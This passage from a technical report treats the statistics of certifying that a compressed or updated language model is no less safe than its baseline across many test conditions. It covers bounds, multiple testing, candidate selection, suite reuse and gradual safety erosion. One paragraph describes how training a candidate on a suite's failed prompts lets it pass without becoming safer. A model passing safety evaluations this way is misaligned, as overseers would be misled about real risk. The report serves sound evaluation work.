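That is good evidence against a collapse like those under AWQ. If one of the six models had a true loss of 12 points, fewer than one in 1,000 evaluations on 220 prompts would show a loss of 2.73 points or less, even with 20% discordance. The evidence against a 5-point loss is much weaker. With 10% discordance, about one in seven evaluations would show a loss of 2.73 points or less if the true loss were 5 points. The 2.73 points is an absolute change, so it could be a gain or a loss. If it was a loss, the 95% upper bound for that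 row alone would be 6.2 points, and a bound covering all six rows would be higher. The figure also gives no limit for a seventh model or for prompts in another language. Kadadekar ran no equivalence tests and treats Q5_K_M as a "conservative review floor" rather than a format that developers can approve without testing.

### Prompts that turn from safe to unsafe

If the discordance rate is d and the loss is L, the share of prompts that turned from safe to unsafe is (d + L) / 2. For example, with 10% discordance and no loss, 5% of prompts turned from safe to unsafe.

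Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a *negative flip*. They compared successive versions of open models on 164 programming problems and found that each update within a model family broke 10 to 17 solutions that had worked. Their *negative flip rate* is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model gets wrong. By this definition, the Portuguese condition has a rate of 6.4%, since 15 of the baseline's 233 safe responses became unsafe. Dividing by all 248 prompts gives 6.0%. The two figures differ more when the baseline is often unsafe, so a report should give the denominator.

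Many answers can flip while the overall score barely changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* included a test of factual knowledge about AI as a control. Under map-reduce, 30.9% of the answers on this test switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 points because about 16% got worse and 15% got better. On the sycophancy questions, 336 of 2,473 answers stopped agreeing with the user and 330 started to, a net improvement of a quarter of a point. *Where Did the Update Go?* reports that a medical update raised a model's accuracy on non-medical questions by 1.1 points, while 7.7% of its answers to those questions switched between right and wrong.

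A loss of zero can still hide harm, because prompts seldom matter equally. A candidate that stops telling ten crude jokes and starts answering ten requests for poison recipes has a loss of zero. If the prompts that got worse have something in common, such as a topic or a kind of slang, the team can list it as a separate condition, and the flips will show up as a loss. *Where Did the Update Go?* found that editing a single fact into a model can look harmless on average and still change every answer in one subset of inputs. If the flips follow no pattern, dividing the prompts into recognisable conditions will not reveal them.

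If conditions are divided as finely as possible, each prompt becomes its own condition. With one response per prompt, a single flip from safe to unsafe then makes the observed maximum loss 100 points, and nearly every candidate would fail by chance. *Where Did the Update Go?* reports that in open-ended chat, processing the same requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses. The team can measure its own noise level by running the baseline twice and counting the flips between the runs. Reading the negative flips and sorting them by severity makes more sense than including single prompts in the maximum.

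### Conditions that are not on the list

How a team chose its 20 test conditions determines whether good results on them are evidence about a 21st. Suppose the team drew them at random from the population of all conditions in which people use the model, measured each loss without error, and found every loss below 5 points. If a share q of the population has a loss of 5 points or more, the chance of drawing 20 conditions with smaller losses is (1 − q)²⁰. This chance falls below 5% once q exceeds 13.9%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 14% of the population has a loss of 5 points or more. Lowering that limit to 5% requires a sample of 59 conditions, all with losses below 5 points.

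The 14% refers to whatever population the team drew from. If it drew conditions in proportion to traffic, up to 14% of traffic could be in bad conditions. If it gave every language an equal chance, the limit is 14% of languages, however many people speak them. The limit is slightly lower when the population is known and finite. With 20 good results from a list of exactly 100 languages, at most 12 of the 100 are bad.

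Measurement error loosens the limit. If the team's test caught a bad condition 80% of the time, 20 passes would allow 17% of the population to be bad. None of these figures limits the size of the losses, so the maximum over the whole population could be far above 5 points.

If the team picked its 20 conditions by hand, it cannot derive such a percentage. To argue that the rest must be safer because it chose the hardest ones, it has to assume that it can tell in advance which conditions are hard. In Kadadekar's matrix, each of the 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. Sheng and Lu tried to predict negative flips from the models' confidence and from differences between their outputs, but no signal was best across all tasks or updates.

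Kadadekar had more success with a screen based on changes in the wording of refusals. It flagged all nine of the worst compressed versions, along with a borderline tenth, and rated 23 of the 45 as low risk. But Kadadekar set the screen's weights and cut-offs on those same 45 versions, so it may do worse on other data.

Hand-picking is still the best way to cover conditions already known to matter. A team that also wants to generalise beyond those conditions can draw a second group at random and report it separately.

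Unlisted *kinds of failure* pose a similar problem. With 248 clean responses, the 95% upper bound on the rate of a single kind is still 1.2%. If none of ten listed kinds appeared, the bound on the most common of them is ln(10 / 0.05) / 248, or 2.1%, using a simple formula from *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026). Colombi and colleagues prove that no useful limit fixed before seeing the data can work if the number of kinds is unlimited, because a sample can miss even a common kind, and with enough such kinds it will almost certainly miss one. A bound that uses the data can still work, and they derive one for the case where the rates of all the kinds add up to a finite total.

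### Extreme-value estimates and adversarial inputs

Extreme-value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. A common method keeps only the scores above a high threshold and fits a curve to the amounts by which they exceed it. The share of these excesses larger than y is

(1 + ξy / σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and the *tail index* ξ sets how quickly large values become rare. A positive ξ means a heavy tail, in which very large values remain fairly likely. At zero the tail shrinks exponentially, and a negative ξ means that there is an upper limit.

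With a good fit, a team could extrapolate beyond the worst response it has seen. For example, after scoring 30,000 responses for severity, it could estimate the severity that one response in 100,000 would exceed. The method needs graded scores, because a score of safe or unsafe has no tail, and it needs many of them. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) requires at least 500 scores above the threshold, so a team that scored each condition by its loss and kept the top 5% would need 10,000 conditions instead of 20.

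Zhou asked whether the tail index could separate models with similar average toxicity, both overall and over their worst tenth of responses. Four open models completed prompts from a standard toxicity set, and a classifier scored the completions from 0 to 1. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97. Only 100 scores lay above the threshold, but a standard check of the curve's fit found no problem. With 30,000 prompts, the two values were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

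In the larger runs, tail indices of 0.9 to 1.2 suggested heavy tails in all four models, but the curve fitted three of them badly because the classifier's scores can't exceed 1 and pile up near that limit. When Zhou put the scores on a scale without limits and raised the threshold, the indices fell to between −0.18 and zero, which means light tails, so the apparent heavy tails came from the classifier's scale and not from the models. For most teams, the average over the worst tenth of responses is a better summary of the tail because it requires no fitted curve, though it can't be extrapolated to rarer events.

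Even a well-fitted tail describes only prompts from the source that the team sampled. If an attacker's prompt is so unlike ordinary traffic that nothing similar appears in 30,000 draws, the fitted curve won't reflect it. The limit on bad conditions doesn't account for attackers either. If 14% of conditions are bad, an attacker who finds one can use it for every request.

A search for attacks can provide evidence for a lower bound on the maximum loss. If testers find an attack method that produces a 30-point loss, and fresh prompts confirm it, the maximum over any list of conditions that includes that method is at least 30 points.

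## Estimating and bounding the maximum loss

The team tests its 20 conditions and observes a loss in each. The largest observed loss is the obvious estimate of the maximum loss, but it is usually too high.

### Why the largest observed loss is biased

If the candidate is exactly as safe as the baseline in every condition, the observed losses still scatter around zero. With 20 independent estimates, each with a standard error of 2 points, the largest observed loss averages 1.87 standard errors, or 3.7 points. Such a candidate will therefore usually appear several points less safe in at least one condition.

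On average, the largest observed loss does not underestimate the maximum true loss, because it is at least as large as the observed loss in the truly worst condition, which averages to the maximum true loss. The size of the bias depends on how many conditions come close to the worst. If one condition has a true loss of 5 points and the other 19 have none, the largest observed loss averages about 5.4 points. If that one condition has a true loss of 10 points instead, the bias almost disappears.

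Spreading the same number of prompts over more conditions increases the bias, because each estimated loss is noisier and the maximum is taken over more of them. The table shows this for different divisions of the team's 4,960 prompts, assuming that no condition has a true loss.

| Conditions | Prompts in each | Standard error | Average largest observed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 992 | 1.0 points | 1.2 points |
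| 20 | 248 | 2.0 points | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 99 | 3.2 points | 7.1 points |
| 100 | about 50 | 4.5 points | about 11 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same effect in measures of how unevenly a model performs across groups. When they simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, every measure they tried overstated the true differences, and the error grew with the number of groups. They also trained a classifier on census data to identify high earners. With ordinary intervals, its success at identifying high earners appeared to vary by race and by age, but once they corrected for the noise within each group, the intervals included zero.

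The largest observed loss overestimates the largest true loss on average, but it can be too low in any one evaluation. If one true loss is 5 points and the other 19 are zero, all 20 observed losses fall below 5 about 44% of the time, so the team can't use the largest observed loss as an upper bound.

### An upper bound that needs no correction

To get a valid bound, the team computes a 95% upper confidence bound for each condition and takes the largest of the 20. This looks as if it should fail, because each bound can be too low 5% of the time. With 20 independent conditions, the chance that all the bounds hold at once is only 0.95²⁰, or 36%. The largest of them is still a valid 95% upper bound on the maximum loss, for the following reason:

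1. Let w be the condition with the largest true loss, or any one of them if there is a tie. The two models and the list of conditions determine w, so it is the same in every repeated evaluation, even though the team doesn't know which condition it is.
2. In at least 95% of repeated evaluations, the bound for w lies above the true loss in w, which is the maximum loss.
3. The largest of the 20 bounds is at least as high as the bound for w.
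4. The largest bound therefore lies above the maximum loss in at least 95% of repeated evaluations.

The statement about the maximum is correct as long as the bound for w holds, even if some of the other 19 bounds are wrong, for example if the French bound falls below the true French loss. The argument doesn't require the conditions to be independent, so the team can use the same prompts in several of them. It also works with a separate margin for each condition, if w is the condition for which loss minus margin is largest.

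In the running example, the Portuguese bound is 5.3 points, so the bound on the maximum loss is at least 5.3 points whatever happened in the other 19 conditions. The team therefore can't claim that every loss is below 5 points.

The bound is often much higher than it needs to be. For a candidate with no true loss in any condition, it averages about 7 points, the sum of an average largest observed loss of 3.7 points and a 3.3-point allowance for noise. It would be too low for that candidate only if all 20 separate bounds were too low, which practically never happens. The chance that the bound is too low gets close to 5% only when one condition is much worse than the rest.

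### Intersection-union tests

Under this bound, the team releases the candidate only if the largest upper bound is below the margin, so the candidate has to pass the non-inferiority test in every condition. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. The team hopes to establish that the loss is below the margin in all conditions (an intersection) by rejecting the hypothesis that it reaches the margin in at least one, such as Portuguese or French (a union). *Familial inference* (2022) credits the method to Berger (1982) and describes it as the opposite of Roy's *union-intersection test* (1953), in which a single significant result is enough.

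Each part of the test keeps the full 5% level. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) states that the union can be rejected only if the largest p-value is at or below the chosen level. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for model upgrades by considering one condition that breaks its margin. The upgrade can be released only if that condition falsely passes, which happens at most 5% of the time.

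The equivalence test TOST is an example with two parts, and neither part needs a stricter significance level because both must succeed. Berger and Hsu use this idea in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets* to simplify and unify the tests that generic drugs must pass.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, explain what needs correcting by counting the chances of making each mistake. At Spotify, where they work, a product change may have to pass non-inferiority tests on several measures before it can go out. Because every test must succeed, adding tests gives a harmful change no extra chances to get through, but it does give a harmless change more chances to fail. A team that requires every test to pass should therefore keep each one at the 5% significance level and plan for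 more power.

The test can be very conservative. For two independent tests with both true values at the margin, *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives a false-pass rate of 0.25% at the 5% level, the square of the usual rate. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* mentions a proposal to raise the level of each test to recover some power. This would be a mistake for a safety test. If 19 conditions have clearly improved and one has a loss at the margin, the chance of a false release is close to the full level of a single test, so raising that level from 5% to 10% would double the risk in the case the team is worried about.

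### What the joint claim costs

With 248 prompts per condition, a candidate with no true loss passes each non-inferiority test 80% of the time. If the conditions are independent, it passes all 20 tests about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). Schultzberg and colleagues make the same calculation for ten measures and get less than 11%.

For an 80% chance of passing all 20, the chance in each condition has to be the twentieth root of 0.8, or 98.9%. In the sample-size formula, this replaces 0.842 with 2.29:

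n = (1.645 + 2.29)² × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 620 prompts per condition.

Schultzberg and colleagues divide the allowed 20% failure rate equally among the tests, 1% each. This division works however the conditions are correlated, and it leads to a sample size of 631 prompts. The table shows how the bound and the chance of passing change for a candidate with no true loss.

| Prompts per condition | Average bound on the maximum loss | Passes all 20 |
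|---|---|---|
| 248 | 7.0 points | 1% |
| 400 | 5.6 points | 26% |
| 620 | 4.5 points | 80% |
| 990 | 3.5 points | 99% |

The test with 620 prompts per condition takes 24,800 responses from the two models together. For an agent that costs $10 a run, the test would cost $248,000, about two and a half times as much as the original. The test is also sized for a candidate with no loss. If one condition has a true loss of 2.5 points, well inside the margin, the candidate passes only about half the time.

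A team could save money by merging its 20 conditions into five broad ones. With 992 prompts in each, a harmless candidate would pass more than 99% of the time. But the saving is real only if the team cares about the loss averaged over each broad condition.

### The 32-condition simulation

Zhang and colleagues also ran their one-condition simulation with 8 and 32 conditions, keeping the 2-point margin and 512 examples per condition. In the harmful case, one condition still had a loss of 2.2 points, and the others each improved by 8 points. In the safe case, every condition improved by 1 point. They ran each setting 20,000 times.

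| Candidate and release rule | 1 condition | 8 conditions | 32 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no excess over the margin detected | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful, non-inferiority at 5% in each condition | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Harmful, non-inferiority at a corrected level | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.05% |
| Safe, non-inferiority at 5% in each condition | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |
| Safe, non-inferiority at a corrected level | 96.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% |

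With 32 conditions, the rule that blocks only detected harm released the harmful candidate 99.7% of the time. To prevent false alarms, that rule divides the 5% level by the number of conditions, so each added condition raised the evidence needed to detect harm in the one bad condition. The uncorrected non-inferiority rule released the candidate 2.6% of the time, and the rate hardly depended on the number of conditions.

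This protection reduced the safe candidate's pass rate from 96% with one condition to 24% with 32, although the candidate was better than the baseline in every condition. Dividing the level by 32 as well would have reduced its chance of passing to almost zero, for protection that the uncorrected rule already provided. With 2,048 examples per condition, the safe candidate passed essentially every time under the uncorrected rule.

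The safe candidate also passed more often when conditions shared examples. It passed 24% of the time with no shared random variation, 63% when half of the variation on each example was common to all 32 conditions, and 96% when all of it was. Harmful releases stayed below 3% in the fully shared case. A safety team might get part of this benefit by translating one set of prompts into all its languages, but the test would then cover fewer distinct requests. The gain depends on how strongly the difference between the two models' scores on each prompt correlates across languages.

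The simulation is a fair test of the statistics because Zhang and colleagues chose a case close to the worst, with one condition just over the margin and the rest far from it. It does not measure how often real updates resemble that case.

### The digits experiment

In their experiment on handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues treated each of the ten digits as a condition. In the first round, they continued training the baseline on only the digits 0 to 4 so that it would forget the others. Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then looked for a compromise by blending the old and new networks' parameters, which raised average accuracy to about 94.9%. They repeated the process with five random seeds, and all five blended candidates failed certification.

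The second round, in which training continued on all ten digits, ended the same way.

Some of these rejections may have been correct. On separate data, one first-round candidate did 11.4 points worse than the baseline on its worst digit, a difference of only about four images. The second-round candidates were between 0 and 2.9 points worse on their worst digits. Each of these figures is the largest of ten noisy losses, so they probably overstate the harm.

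The samples were too small to certify even one digit, so the number of conditions was not the main problem. Zhang and colleagues calculate that it would take about 6,658 images of each digit just to reduce the Hoeffding allowance for noise from 41 points to the 3-point margin, and the whole dataset had 1,797 images. A sharper method would need far fewer images, but still more than this test had. If none of the 36 or so test images of a digit goes from right to wrong, the exact 95% upper bound on the loss is still 8 points. Getting that bound below 3 points takes 99 images of each digit with no new errors.

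### Claims that do need correction

A lower bound on the maximum loss supports the opposite claim, that the candidate is worse by at least that much in at least one condition. The team can't use the largest of 20 uncorrected lower bounds, because the result is wrong if any of them is too high. For a harmless candidate, at least one of 20 independent 95% lower bounds will be above zero 64% of the time.

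The usual remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the error rate by the number of tests. The error rate for each condition then falls from 5% to 0.25%, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to 2.81 and the threshold for flagging a condition from 3.3 to 5.6 points. If the true loss in one condition is 5 points, the chance of flagging that condition drops from 80% to about 38%. Restoring the 80% chance takes 533 prompts per condition.

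Whether to correct for multiple testing depends on the claim. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) explains that a single test of one hypothesis needs no correction, however many other hypotheses the researcher tests separately. A team that was interested in Portuguese from the start can report the Portuguese result at the 5% level. But if the team singles out Portuguese because that condition looked worst, its claim is about the worst of 20 conditions and needs the correction.

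Correcting for multiple tests is a poor default when a detection test decides on release, because it reduces false alarms by letting more real losses through. Spotify's full rule requires a change to pass every non-inferiority test and show no significant deterioration on any measure. Schultzberg and colleagues show that adding the deterioration tests can't increase the rate of wrongful releases, since these tests can only block changes. They can also block harmless changes, so the team has to allow for that when it plans the statistical power of its tests.

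The team also needs a correction if it publishes all 20 upper bounds and wants them all to hold at once. Customers in Brazil will treat the Portuguese bound as a guarantee, and customers in Quebec will do the same with the French one. Without a correction, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 bounds is too low, if the conditions are independent. The Bonferroni correction adds 5.6 points to each observed loss instead of 3.3, which raises the Portuguese bound from 5.3 to about 7.6.

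A bootstrap of the maximum can give tighter bounds when the conditions share prompts. The team resamples the prompts with replacement, keeping each prompt's results in all conditions together. It recalculates the 20 losses, measures how many standard errors each has fallen below its original value, and records the largest of these drops. After several thousand rounds, the team uses the 95th percentile of the recorded drops as the multiplier. For independent conditions the multiplier is about 2.80, which is almost no improvement over Bonferroni. If results in all the conditions rise and fall together, it approaches 1.645.

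Resampling the movements avoids adding a second round of noise to losses that already contain one. If the team recorded the largest resampled loss instead, those maxima would average about 5.3 points even with no true loss in any condition. Lum and colleagues demonstrated this problem by bootstrapping the variance between 100 groups. When all the groups performed equally well, the ordinary 95% intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 simulations. Correcting for both rounds of noise raised coverage to more than 99%.

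### Pooled, max-drop and Fisher tests

A team may only want to know whether the candidate is worse in any condition. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine the conditions into a single detection test. All three take no loss in any condition as the null hypothesis. They also assume independent prompts, so they don't suit one set of prompts translated into 20 languages.

The *pooled test* counts the prompts that got worse and those that got better across all conditions and applies McNemar's exact test to the two totals, so large conditions count for more. The result doesn't depend on how the team divides the prompts into conditions, which is an advantage when the divisions are arbitrary.

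The *max-drop test* gives each condition the score (b − c) / √(b + c), where b is the number of prompts that got worse and c the number that got better. Portuguese, with 15 worse and 10 better, scores 1.0. The test then compares the largest score with the largest scores from thousands of simulated evaluations, in which each prompt that changed is equally likely to have got worse or better. The p-value is the share of simulations whose largest score matches or exceeds the observed one. The paper's main text reverses this comparison, so new implementations should follow its pseudocode, which is correct.

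*Fisher's method* calculates a p-value for each condition, adds up their logarithms and multiplies the sum by −2. With 20 conditions and no loss in any of them, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with 40 degrees of freedom. The test flags the candidate when the result exceeds 55.8, which can happen when several p-values are moderately small, even if none is striking alone.

The tests suit different patterns of harm, as approximate calculations for the running example show:

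| True losses | Pooled | Max-drop | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points in one condition, none elsewhere | 14% | 41% | 25% |
| 1 point in all 20 conditions | 72% | 19% | 65% |

Kübler and colleagues found the same ordering in simulations with up to 20 tasks. The pooled test did best when every task got slightly worse, the max-drop test did best when only one did, and Fisher's method was in between. The pooled test is the weakest choice for a team concerned with the maximum loss, because improvements in other conditions can cancel the loss in the worst one.

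One of their compressed models, the 8B Llama model with its weights stored at 8-bit precision, illustrates this. Across their six-benchmark suite, 577 items got worse and 549 got better, and the pooled test gave a p-value of 21%. On GPQA's science questions, 17 items got worse and 4 got better. The model lost 1.1 points on GPQA, compared with 0.1 overall. The max-drop and Fisher tests both flagged the model, with p-values of about 1.3%.

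This may be a real loss on one kind of question, but the evidence is not strong. The researchers ran three tests on each of 17 altered models, so they would expect a few results at that level by chance. Testing the model on new science questions would settle this better than reanalyzing the same 21 discordant items.

### Partial pooling

The max-drop test treats the worst condition separately, and the pooled test ignores it. *Partial pooling*, a compromise for estimating the losses, moves each observed loss toward the average of all conditions, and moves it further when the differences between conditions look like noise. Lum and colleagues point to the statistical literature on random effects and meta-analysis, where the same problem arises in combining studies.

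The calculation starts with the variance of the observed losses. Part of that variance comes from sampling error, so the team subtracts the average squared standard error, a correction that Lum and colleagues trace to Cochran in 1954. What remains, τ², estimates how much the true losses vary. The partially pooled estimate for a condition is

average loss + τ² / (τ² + SE²) × (observed loss − average loss).

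Suppose the 20 observed losses average 0.5 points and have a variance of 6. The squared standard error is 4, so τ² is 6 − 4 = 2 and the multiplier is 2/6, or one third. If the worst condition has an observed loss of 6 points, its partially pooled estimate is 0.5 + 5.5/3, or about 2.3 points. If the variance of the observed losses were 4 or less, every condition's estimate would be 0.5 points.

Taken together, these estimates are usually closer to the true losses than the observed losses are, and they correct much of the bias in the largest observed loss. They are useful for deciding which conditions to investigate. But 20 conditions give only a rough estimate of τ². Even if all the true losses were equal, the observed variance would be 6 or more about 7% of the time.

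The method is unsafe as a basis for release because it assumes that the true losses resemble draws from a single bell curve. A change that breaks one language and leaves the others alone doesn't fit that assumption. Suppose one condition has a true loss of 6 points and the other 19 have none. The true losses then have a variance of 1.8, and the multiplier is typically about 0.31. The 19 good conditions pull the estimate for the bad one down to about 2 points on average, although they contain no information about what went wrong in it. The usual 95% bound built on that estimate is about 3.9 points, so the team would typically certify a condition whose true loss is above the 5-point margin.

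### Retesting the worst condition

If Portuguese looks worst, the team can send both models new Portuguese prompts. The team chose the condition using only the old results, so the new results are free of the selection bias. For a harmless candidate, the worst of 20 observed losses averages 3.7 points on the first test, and the loss in that same condition averages zero on the retest. The team should judge the condition on the new prompts alone, because averaging the two tests would leave about half of the bias.

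Retesting only the condition with the largest observed loss risks retesting the wrong one. If one condition has a true loss of 5 points and the others have none, that condition has the largest observed loss in only about 72% of evaluations. In the other 28%, the team retests a harmless condition, sees the loss disappear, and may wrongly conclude that there is no regression.

Retesting every condition that the detection test flags is safer. With a threshold of 3.3 points, a harmless candidate has one flagged condition on average, so the retest adds about 248 prompts to the original 4,960. If the team confirms a loss only when both tests flag it, the false-alarm rate per condition is 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, the same as with the Bonferroni correction. The chance of confirming a 5-point loss in one condition is 80% of 80%, or 64%, compared with 38% for the corrected single test. Using 620 prompts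 for each retest raises that chance to 79%, but the team still misses any loss that the first test did not flag.

A retest can also undermine a bounding claim if it gives a condition a second chance to pass. A condition with a true loss of 5 points passes a non-inferiority test 5% of the time. If the team retests every condition that fails and accepts a pass on either attempt, that rate rises to 9.75%. To keep the rate within 5%, the team can decide before the first test to allow one retest and use a 2.5% level for both tests.

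## Testing several candidates and successive updates

The guarantees so far apply to one candidate that the developer chose before seeing the test results. But developers often choose among several candidates, such as copies of a model saved at different points in training, and they replace the released model repeatedly.

### Choosing among candidates

A candidate with a true loss of 5 points in one condition passes that condition's non-inferiority test 5% of the time. If the team has 10 such candidates, tests each on fresh prompts and releases any that passes, the chance of a harmful release can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With 20 candidates, it can reach 64%. Each test still has a 5% error rate, but the team is choosing from the candidates whose sampling errors most favored them.

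Zhang and colleagues simulated testing 100 candidates, each with a loss of 2.05 points, above the margin of 2, using 2,048 examples per candidate. A single candidate would have passed about 3.6% of the time. When any passing candidate could be released, 97.5% of trials ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% error rate by 100 reduced that to 3.0%. The simulation treated the candidates' results as independent. Copies from one training run make many of the same mistakes, so without the correction their rate of harmful releases would probably be lower than 97.5%.

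The simplest remedy is to use separate data for development and certification. The team compares any number of candidates on development prompts, freezes one, and tests it once on new prompts at the full 5% level. Zhang and colleagues searched up to 441 candidates this way in nine simulated settings of 4,000 trials each and never released a harmful one, partly because the Hoeffding bound they used for certification is conservative.

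If the team wants to certify several candidates on the same prompts, it can divide the 5% error rate among them. Five candidates get 1% each, which takes 402 prompts per condition, instead of 248 for one candidate, for the same 80% chance of passing each condition. A hundred candidates get 0.05% each, which takes 683. The shares needn't be equal, so with five candidates the team could give a clear favourite 4% and the other four 0.25% each. The team doesn't have to divide the error rate again by the number of conditions, because a candidate must pass in all of them.

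A third option is to fix the order of testing in advance. The team tests each candidate at the full 5% level, stops at the first failure, and can release any candidate that passed. This suits a developer looking for the smallest compressed model that is still safe, who can start with the mildest compression and work down. A harmful release requires the first harmful candidate in the order to pass, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the order is a poor guess, but if a harmless candidate fails by chance, the candidates after it are never tested.

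All three remedies depend on what the team does after a failure. Zhang and colleagues end the attempt and return to the baseline. A team that instead repairs the candidate and retests it on the same prompts is again searching until something passes. A repaired candidate needs new prompts, or a plan for repeated testing that the team wrote before the first test.

### Reusing a safety suite

Teams reuse test prompts because good ones are hard to produce. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) simulated a developer who tested 50 modified versions of a prediction model on the same 100 cases, each at the 10% significance level. The starting model was already the best possible, so every modification made it worse. The developer learned only whether each version passed and, when one did, pushed the same change further.

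The procedure approved at least one inferior version 75% of the time. By the last round, the tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking), while the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. The simulated developer was trying to exploit the test, so these figures are closer to a worst case than to normal practice.

The researchers propose releasing only a pass or a fail and correcting for every sequence of results that could have occurred. Each result may lead the developer to build a different next version, so ten updates involve 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible tests. In the running example, dividing the 5% error probability among all of them would require one reused set of about 900 prompts per condition. Ten fresh sets at 0.5% each would require 468 prompts each, or 4,680 in total, so reuse can save writing thousands of prompts. But the developer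 must receive a single result for the whole suite, because a report on which of the 20 conditions failed has over a million possible outcomes per update instead of two.

Dividing the error rate equally is wasteful when most updates are good. Feng and colleagues therefore reassign an approved version's share of the error rate to later tests. In a simulation with 15 mostly beneficial updates, their best procedure approved 5.5 on average, compared with 2 for equal division.

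None of these corrections helps once the suite's prompts enter training. Suppose the team fine-tunes the Portuguese candidate on the 20 prompts it answered unsafely, and it learns to refuse exactly those. Its unsafe rate on the suite drops from 8.1% to zero and it passes, but its rate on other Portuguese requests may hardly change. Reading the failed prompts and adjusting the system prompt to fix them has a similar but milder effect. A team should move any prompt that developers have seen into the development set and replace it with a new one.

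### Ten small losses

Even with fresh prompts for every test, small losses can build up. Suppose the team releases ten updates, and each raises the rate of unsafe responses in Portuguese by 1.25 percentage points. The 248-prompt detection test flags a loss of that size about 15% of the time, so each update passes with probability 0.847. If the tests are independent, all ten updates pass with probability 0.847¹⁰ ≈ 19%. The unsafe rate has then risen by 12.5 points, which would take a model from 6% to 18.5%.

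The losses from the first four updates already add up to 5 points, and there is a 51% chance that all four updates pass. If the discordance rate were still 10%, comparing the fourth update directly with the original would miss that loss only 20% of the time.

The 19% figure depends on the tests' sampling errors being independent, which they aren't when the same suite is reused. If the suite happens to contain too few of the prompts on which the updates make the model worse, every test errs in the same direction, and the chance that all ten pass could approach 85%.

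A non-inferiority test does not prevent this, because its margins add up too. Ten updates that each stay within a 5-point margin could together lose almost 50 points. More prompts make the problem worse. Ten updates that each lose 1.25 points would all pass less than 1% of the time with 248 prompts, because the test would hold back many acceptable candidates, but 83% of the time with 990 prompts. Each certificate would still be correct, because each loss is within the 5-point margin.

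### Fixed references and loss budgets

Drug researchers call this gradual decline *bio-creep*. It can happen when each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software with a 5-point margin. In one simulation the proposed versions slowly got worse, and in another they improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The table gives the approved software's final sensitivity, which is the share of true cases it detected.

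| Each new version must be acceptable compared with | Slow decline | Improvement, then ups and downs |
|---|---|---|
| the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| (no updates allowed) | 78.8% | 69.7% |

Comparing with the first version prevented the slow decline but let later versions lose much of the gain once the software had improved. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both simulations. A candidate must pass all the comparisons, so they need no correction for multiple testing. When every proposal was a large improvement, this rule was slower to approve updates, and sensitivity averaged 75.3% over the whole run, compared with 77.1% for the rule that used only the last version.

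For the running example, a *fixed reference* means testing every update against the original model with a total margin of 5 points. The fourth 1.25-point update brings the total change to that margin, so it passes at most 5% of the time. The team has to keep the original model running, and the test will need more prompts as later versions' results differ from the original's more often. If the discordance rate rises to 20%, the test needs 495 prompts per condition instead of 248.

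A *cumulative loss budget* divides the 5 points among the updates instead. With ten updates, each gets a margin of half a point, and each test needs about 24,700 prompts per condition. The team could also deduct each update's upper confidence bound from the budget. But with 248 prompts, a harmless update uses up 3.3 points on average, so the budget would usually run out at the second update. Adding up the ten observed losses and allowing for their combined error is more efficient, but that allowance is still 10.4 points. A direct comparison with the original on 248 prompts needs an allowance of only 4.7 points, even at 20% discordance.

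The fixed reference is therefore the better choice while the original model is available. The team should also compare each new version with the current model, and move the reference forward when a new version proves clearly safer. Zhang and colleagues mentioned both policies and a third, setting a target for the whole sequence, but tested none of them.

False passes accumulate as well. A team that wants at most a 5% chance of any harmful release over ten updates can allow 0.5% for each. If there is no limit on the number of updates, the allowance for each must shrink towards zero until almost nothing can pass, a problem known as *alpha-death*. Feng, Emerson and Simon avoid it by limiting the errors within a moving window of 15 rounds. They acknowledge that their two rules can't control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the improvement. They suggest that experts could carry out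 a full review every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling the updates in between.

### Stopping early

A team may also want to look at the results while a test is running and stop once they are clear. With an ordinary test, each look adds another chance of error, and five evenly spaced looks raise a 5% error rate to about 13%. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks the p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

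An *e-process*, a running version of the e-values that Koobs and Koning use for margins, lets testers check results any number of times without invalidating the test. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains that the product of e-values computed at different times remains valid.

The usual explanation is a bet. To test whether the Portuguese loss is at least 5 points, the team starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

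**1 + λ(0.05 − X),**

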